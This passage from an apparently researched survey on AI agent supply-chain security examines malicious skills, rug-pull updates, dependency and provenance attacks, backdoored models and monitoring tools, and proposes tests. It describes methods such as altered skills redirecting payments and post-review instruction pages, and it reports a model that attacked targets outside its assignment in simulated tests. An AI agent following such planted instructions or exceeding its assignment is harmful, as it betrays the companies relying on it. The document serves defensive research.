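The marker may have inflated ShieldNet's own results. Every malicious case in the benchmark contains one, since the researchers discarded the cases that didn't, and the traffic that ShieldNet reads in the time-tool example still includes pings. A model trained on such data could learn to detect the marker instead of the attack. Yuan and colleagues report no test with the markers removed. They show that ShieldNet detects three techniques that weren't in its training data, with F1 scores of 0.949 to 0.982, and suggest that it has learned what harmless traffic looks like. But those techniques also came with markers, so the result doesn't rule out that ShieldNet is detecting the markers.

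Nearly all tool calls in daily use are harmless, so even a low false positive rate can produce regular false alarms. ShieldNet's rate for single calls is 0.8%. If an agent made 1,000 harmless calls a day, ShieldNet would raise about eight false alarms, which one person could probably check. GPT-5.2 would raise about 126 on the same traffic.

ShieldNet needs to decrypt traffic to achieve these figures. Without decryption, it flagged 89.6% of harmless tools, because ordinary encrypted traffic looks like data being stolen. The company must therefore let the monitor read everything its agents send, including passwords and customer data, and protect the monitor accordingly. ShieldNet also made interactions take about 21% longer.

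Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a network monitor can't detect harm that stays on one machine, such as deleting files or changing permissions. They suggest adding records from the machine itself. Those records probably wouldn't reveal the invoice theft either, because the payment goes from the usual tool to the usual bank in the usual format, and only the account number is wrong.

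## What supply chain tests do not yet measure

Supply chain risk is an expected loss, but benchmarks for malicious skills and tools report detection rates or attack success rates instead. For a component that the invoice company is thinking of adding, the loss depends on a chain of events:

$$\text{Risk} = P(M) \times P(A \mid M) \times P(S \mid M, A) \times P(X \mid M, A, S) \times H$$

$M$ means that the company comes across a malicious component while looking for one that does the job. $A$ means that the component passes the registry's and the company's checks, $S$ that the company or its agent selects it, and $X$ that the agent activates the harmful part. $H$ is the average loss when all four events happen. Each probability after the first covers only components that got through the earlier steps.

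Current benchmarks mostly estimate the later factors. Skill-Inject measures activation, and MCP Security Bench partly measures selection. MalSkillBench partly measures admission, because a scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills admits the other 10%.

Even those rates may not be the conditional rates used in the formula. A company that runs VirusTotal on a skill from ClawHub gains little, since the registry has already done so. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a scanner, tries it on seven registries, and reports 400 confirmed malicious skills, 262 of them in three registries that claim to have security checks. The company needs to know how well its scanner catches the malicious skills that such checks miss, which are probably harder to catch than average.

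The loss $H$ also depends on where the skill runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) points out that the same skill runs in an isolated environment through Claude's API but can run with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, where isolation is optional.

### How common malicious skills are

Published figures for the share of skills that are malicious differ by a factor of more than 100. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At the other extreme, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, cite a March 2026 statement by the technology company Cisco that one campaign, ClawHavoc, had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, or roughly 20% of the registry. If a share $p$ of skills is malicious and a company installs ten at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill is

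$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

The table applies this formula to four counts. The size of the MalSkills collection comes from its name, Wild-Skills-150K.

| Count | Malicious skills | Skills in total | Share | At least one in ten installations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| *MalSkills* | 400 | About 150,000 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| ClawHub's own verdicts, 31 May 2026 | 206 | 67,453 | 0.31% | 3.0% |
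| Cisco, as cited by Ou and colleagues | Over 800 | About 4,000 (implied) | About 20% | 89% |

Much of the gap arises because the counts cover different registries and dates. The first two cover several registries, while Cisco's describes ClawHub at the time of a large attack, when 800 skills could make up a fifth of it. By the end of May, ClawHub had grown so much that the same 800 would have been about 1.2% of its skills. Most of them had probably gone by then. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that ClawHub has removed the skills from these early campaigns or marked them as malicious.

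Counts of malicious skills depend on who counts and how, even for one registry in one season. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported on 3 February that the security firm Koi had found 341 malicious skills there, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Two days later, according to Li and colleagues, another firm, Antiy, put the campaign's total at 1,184 or more. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed only 76 malicious skills in an older copy of ClawHub's listings, but its researchers didn't have time to review every skill their scanner flagged. They also counted republished copies with different names separately, which raises the total.

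A looser definition can raise the figure much further. Li and colleagues cite a study that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. Using that as the share of malicious skills would give a 95% chance of at least one malicious skill in ten installations, but a skill may be vulnerable only because its author was careless. Counts of confirmed malicious skills underestimate the share, because they leave out any that the researchers missed.

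The formula also assumes that the company picks each skill independently and at random, but real malicious skills cluster by publisher. One account published 677 of the 1,184 malicious skills that Antiy counted, and Unit 42 describes a publisher who put identical malicious code into most of their skills. If the company took all ten skills from one publisher, and each publisher's skills were either all malicious or all harmless, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be 20% at Cisco's 20% rate, instead of 89%.

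Companies tend to install popular skills rather than choose at random, and attackers exploit this. Li and colleagues describe campaigns that used automated accounts to inflate download counts and ratings, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category. A better estimate of exposure would weight each skill by how often people install it. A single malicious skill distributed in July 2026 recorded more than 1.7 million installations, yet in an unweighted count it matters no more than a skill that nobody downloaded. The weights would need checking, though, because that campaign also manipulated rankings, and some of the 1.7 million installations may not have come from real users.

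For the invoice company, the low figures are probably a better starting point than 89%, unless it installs from a registry that is under attack. The prevalence estimates still differ by a factor of about 125, which is far more than the differences between models that agent benchmarks measure. In Skill-Inject, the most obedient model followed obviously harmful instructions about eight times as often as the least obedient. A company that switches to the safest model but installs whatever is most popular may therefore be addressing the smaller problem.

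### When a harmless component changes

The invoice skill was harmless when the company met, admitted and selected it, so an estimate of how many components are malicious on the day of installation would not count it. Estimating the risk of a rug pull requires the rate at which installed components turn malicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company has 30 third-party components and each has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in any month. If these chances are independent, the company has about a 51% chance of at least one rug pull within two years, even if its checks at installation were perfect.

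Nobody has a reliable figure to replace the 0.1%, but the mechanism is well understood. Li and colleagues explain that a user approves a skill once, and the approval applies to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its files. The approval therefore covers any later changes to the files, whoever makes them. The skills standard provides no way to tell the user that the content has changed.

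To measure this, a tester would install a harmless skill, let the agent use it for several sessions and then publish an altered version. The test would record whether the harness fetched the update and asked for approval again, whether any scanner ran again and whether the agent carried out the new instruction. It would also need harmless updates, because otherwise a harness that blocks every update would get a perfect score. SkillHarm covers part of this with skills that rewrite their own files, but in the invoice attack the new version comes from the publisher.

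An attacker can also leave the skill's files alone and change something they refer to. In June 2026, researchers at the company Air Security got a skill through review at a community repository and advertised it on Instagram to designers and marketers. Its files contained nothing malicious but directed the agent to a documentation page, where the researchers put the attack after the skill had passed review. Li and colleagues report that every scanner applied to the skill found nothing and that the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents. This shows that the attack works, but its success rate can't be calculated because Li and colleagues don't report how many agents read the page and ignored it.

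The same researchers scanned 142,836 published skills and judged that 17,822 (12.5%) refer to at least one untrusted outside source of instructions. Most of these references may be harmless, but a benchmark could identify the dangerous ones only by tracking what the outside pages serve over time.

Li and colleagues suggest tying the user's approval to a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes whenever they do. This would catch the sentence added to the invoice skill but not the Air Security attack, where the files stayed the same. Because users would tire of approving every update, they also propose asking again only when a change exceeds some threshold. This is risky for the invoice company, because one extra sentence about bank details could easily fall below the threshold.

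### Dependencies of dependencies

A skill's script may use a software package, which may depend on other packages. In January 2026, the security firm SafeDep showed how an attacker can exploit this when a script names a package without specifying a version. A common Python tool fetches the current version each time the script runs, so an attacker can publish a malicious version after the review. A scanner can't find the malicious code during the review because the code doesn't exist yet.

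Language models that write skills can invent plausible names for packages that don't exist. Li and colleagues cite a report of attackers finding such names in published skills and registering them. The next agent to run one of those skills installs the attacker's package.

SafeDep's demonstration covers only the first link in the chain. A fuller test would use a skill that needs package A, which needs package B. The tester would replace B in a private registry with a version that leaves a harmless marker, then record whether the marker appears when the agent runs the skill and whether the company's scanner had listed B. Longer chains would show how many levels of dependencies the scanner checks.

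The standard remedy is a lockfile, which sets the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. Li and colleagues think this would close the gap with almost no extra work for skill authors. It probably would for skills that have one, so a registry could usefully report what share of its skills have a complete lockfile. However, a lockfile also keeps a version with a known flaw in use until someone updates the file.

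### Who published it, and which model is running

*Provenance* is the record of where a component came from and who has changed it. Li and colleagues write that no skill marketplace ties a publication to a verified identity. During the ClawHavoc campaign, ClawHub accepted skills from any account more than a week old, and the twelve accounts behind the 1,184 skills Antiy identified looked like other new publishers' accounts.

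A provenance test would try to get fake or altered skills installed. The tester could publish a skill under a name one letter away from a popular one, alter a signed skill without signing it again, or take over an abandoned publisher name in a copy of the registry. The test would measure the share of attempts that the registry accepts, the share that the agent's software then installs, and how often an agent picks the imitation when the real skill is also available. ClawHub's proposed digital signature is a first step towards a defence, but a signature shows only which key signed a skill. If a thief has the publisher's signing key as well as the account, the malicious update to the invoice skill would carry a valid signature.

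A company may also download a backbone model with a hidden trigger trained into it, like those in BackdoorLLM. For a deployed agent, a tester could mix sabotaged models with clean ones, put them all through the company's usual acceptance tests and count how many sabotaged ones pass. The tester could also replace the approved model afterwards and check whether anyone notices.

These two tests need different defences. A signed record of how a developer trained a model could reveal the replacement. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a tool, AIBoMGen, that produces such records during training. The record wouldn't reveal a trigger that entered through training data the developer believed to be clean. Baek and colleagues list reliably detecting triggered behaviour as an open question.

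### Shared components and slow clean-up

Testing one agent at a time also misses what happens when many agents share a component. Suppose a company has 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of compromise. If the agents use unrelated components, usually no more than two will be compromised. If the entire risk comes from one shared skill, there is a 99% chance that none are compromised and a 1% chance that all 100 are compromised together. Both cases average one compromised agent, so an average attack success rate can't distinguish them, even though losing all 100 at once could bankrupt the company.

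A test of skill sharing would place one altered skill in a library used by a group of agents and record how many agents do harm, how quickly, and whether the attack reaches agents that never loaded the skill. The Air Security demonstration shows the possible scale of such an attack. There is less evidence that attacks spread from agent to agent, and Li and colleagues found no documented case of this in a real deployment of skills.

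After somebody discovers a malicious skill, the loss depends on how long copies stay in use. In the July 2026 campaign, the hosting platforms removed the listings within twelve hours of learning about them. But copies remained on other sites and on the machines of users who had already installed the skill, because the skills standard has no way to send a recall notice. The same installation file had also been available from seven places. Removing listings faster protects future users, but doesn't help a company that has already installed the skill.

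Deleting the skill may not be enough either. A skill can add instructions to files such as AGENTS.md, which many agents read at startup, and those instructions remain after the skill is deleted. Stolen credentials also keep working until someone replaces them.

A company could measure all this with something like a fire drill. It would install a harmless marked skill across its agents, announce that the skill is malicious and time several events:

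- the registry removes the listing;
- the last installed copy stops running;
- staff have replaced every password and key that the skill could read;
- a fresh session shows no trace of the skill's instructions.

The last of these times matters most, and published incident accounts rarely include it. The twelve hours for the July campaign cover only the first.

### How little of the research covers these questions

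*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) reviews 50 papers relevant to agent security and records which trust boundaries each one studies. Seventeen papers study the boundary between an agent and the content it reads. Only 2 study the boundary between an organisation and its software suppliers, and both are older works on general software security included as background. By this count, none of the 45 papers directly about agents covers the supply chain boundary.

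The count is somewhat out of date because the search ended in March 2026, five months after Anthropic introduced the skill format and before MalSkillBench and the July campaign. Newer work has filled part of the gap by testing scanners and malicious skills, but much less of it covers updates, provenance or recovery.

Chen and colleagues also checked ten benchmarks, including AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, against eight measures that they consider important for running an agent platform. None of the benchmarks measures how quickly a platform can withdraw a component's permissions, how long recovery takes after an attack, or whether actions carry a verifiable record of their source. The selection partly explains this, since most of these benchmarks were designed to test prompt injection. The researchers add that some of the missing measures need standards that don't exist yet. For example,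 nobody can measure how often a tool exceeds its declared permissions if tools don't have to declare any.

Baek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own set of papers. They find that researchers have demonstrated several kinds of malicious tool but have done little systematic testing of provenance, the integrity of updates, compromised dependencies or behaviour after installation. One of their 13 open questions is how to keep authenticating and monitoring tools and skills whose behaviour changes after deployment, and how to revoke them if necessary. Both reviews include AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, so they aren't independent evidence of the gap.

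### What a bill of materials can show

Security teams worried about suppliers often ask first for a bill of materials. Dutta and Moharir argue that an ordinary software bill of materials isn't enough for an agent, because a list of packages doesn't show whether the agent can send an email without approval. Their format, AgentRiskBOM, also records the agent's tools, permissions, memory, credentials, approval rules and logs.

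Dutta and Moharir filled in the AgentRiskBOM format for 13 open-source agents, using the agents' documentation, and compared its coverage with that of other formats. AgentRiskBOM scored 14 out of 16, against 1 for a software bill of materials and 1.5 to 2 for two formats designed for AI models. But Dutta and Moharir chose the 16 items, 13 of which AgentRiskBOM records in full and the other formats don't record at all. The comparison shows that the older formats omit these items, but not that recording them prevents attacks.

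The AgentRiskBOM study reports that its format makes 100% of the study's risk categories visible, compared with 10.5% for a software bill of materials. A category counts as visible if the format has the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. The study included no attacks and did not test whether reviewers could find the risks.

In the experiment most relevant to rug pulls, the researchers made 33 changes to the completed records, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or switching off a log. A program compared the old and new versions of each record and identified every change correctly. This is a useful check that the program works, but the result is unsurprising because the researchers changed only fields that the program compares. A malicious publisher would change the component and leave the record alone. The paper also doesn't report how many harmless changes the program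 would flag.

The format's risk scores are less settled. When Dutta and Moharir scored the agents with a second formula, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave the same risk label to only 6 of the 13 agents. One measure in the paper puts seven agents in a high-risk group, while the main score rates only one of them "High". Dutta and Moharir sensibly describe the scores as a way to decide what to review first and warn against treating them as a certificate.

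They also acknowledge that the record is only as accurate as the declarations in it, which is a serious limitation for skills. A skill's author can list the tools that the skill may use. Claude Code uses this list when authorising tools, but according to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it. A bill of materials that copied the list would therefore be accurate for a skill run in Claude Code but not for the same skill run through the SDK.

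The altered invoice skill adds no tools or permissions. If the company records only the skill's name, the record will stay the same. If it records a hash of the instruction file and recalculates the hash before each use, it can detect that the file has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. To find that out, someone would still have to read the new sentence and call the supplier.

A bill of materials may be more valuable after an attack than before one. Once the company knows that the invoice skill is malicious, an accurate record lets it find every agent that uses the skill in minutes. A test could measure this benefit by running the fire drill with and without the record and comparing the clean-up times. Dutta and Moharir's evaluation doesn't include such a test, but their format would suit one.

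The Internet-Draft by Han and colleagues includes related checks for whether an agent has a list of its components and whether it uses an allowlist, which restricts the agent to components that the company has approved. A pass shows that these controls exist, but not how carefully the company reviews components. A company that approves whatever its staff request could pass with a complete list that includes the malicious skills.

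An allowlist can also keep approving a component after it has changed. If the invoice company's list identifies the skill by name, the malicious version will still be approved. To estimate the remaining risk, which a yes-or-no check can't measure, a tester would have to submit a known set of malicious components and updates, then measure how many get onto the list and how long they stay there.

### Agents as the source of the attack

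An agent can also attack the supply chain itself, but these tests treat it only as the victim of somebody else's component. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, an article from The Next Web (September 2026), reports that in some simulated runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release model from OpenAI carried out a supply chain attack that nobody had requested, against targets outside its assignment. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters for cyber attacks, and the targets weren't real, so the results don't show how often a deployed agent would do this.

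A hijacked agent could have the same effect without having any such tendency. The July 2026 campaign stole the access tokens that developers use to publish packages. An attacker with a stolen token can publish a malicious update under the developer's name, and the update may reach other agents, which then steal more tokens. $P(M)$, the chance of meeting a malicious component, would then rise with the number of agents already compromised, and a prevalence figure from last month would be too low.

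Testing for this requires an environment where the agent can publish packages and skills as well as install them. The tester would give a coding agent publishing rights in a private registry, set it an ordinary task, and record every package or skill it uploads or changes without permission. A second group of agents that install from the same registry would show how far the damage spreads.
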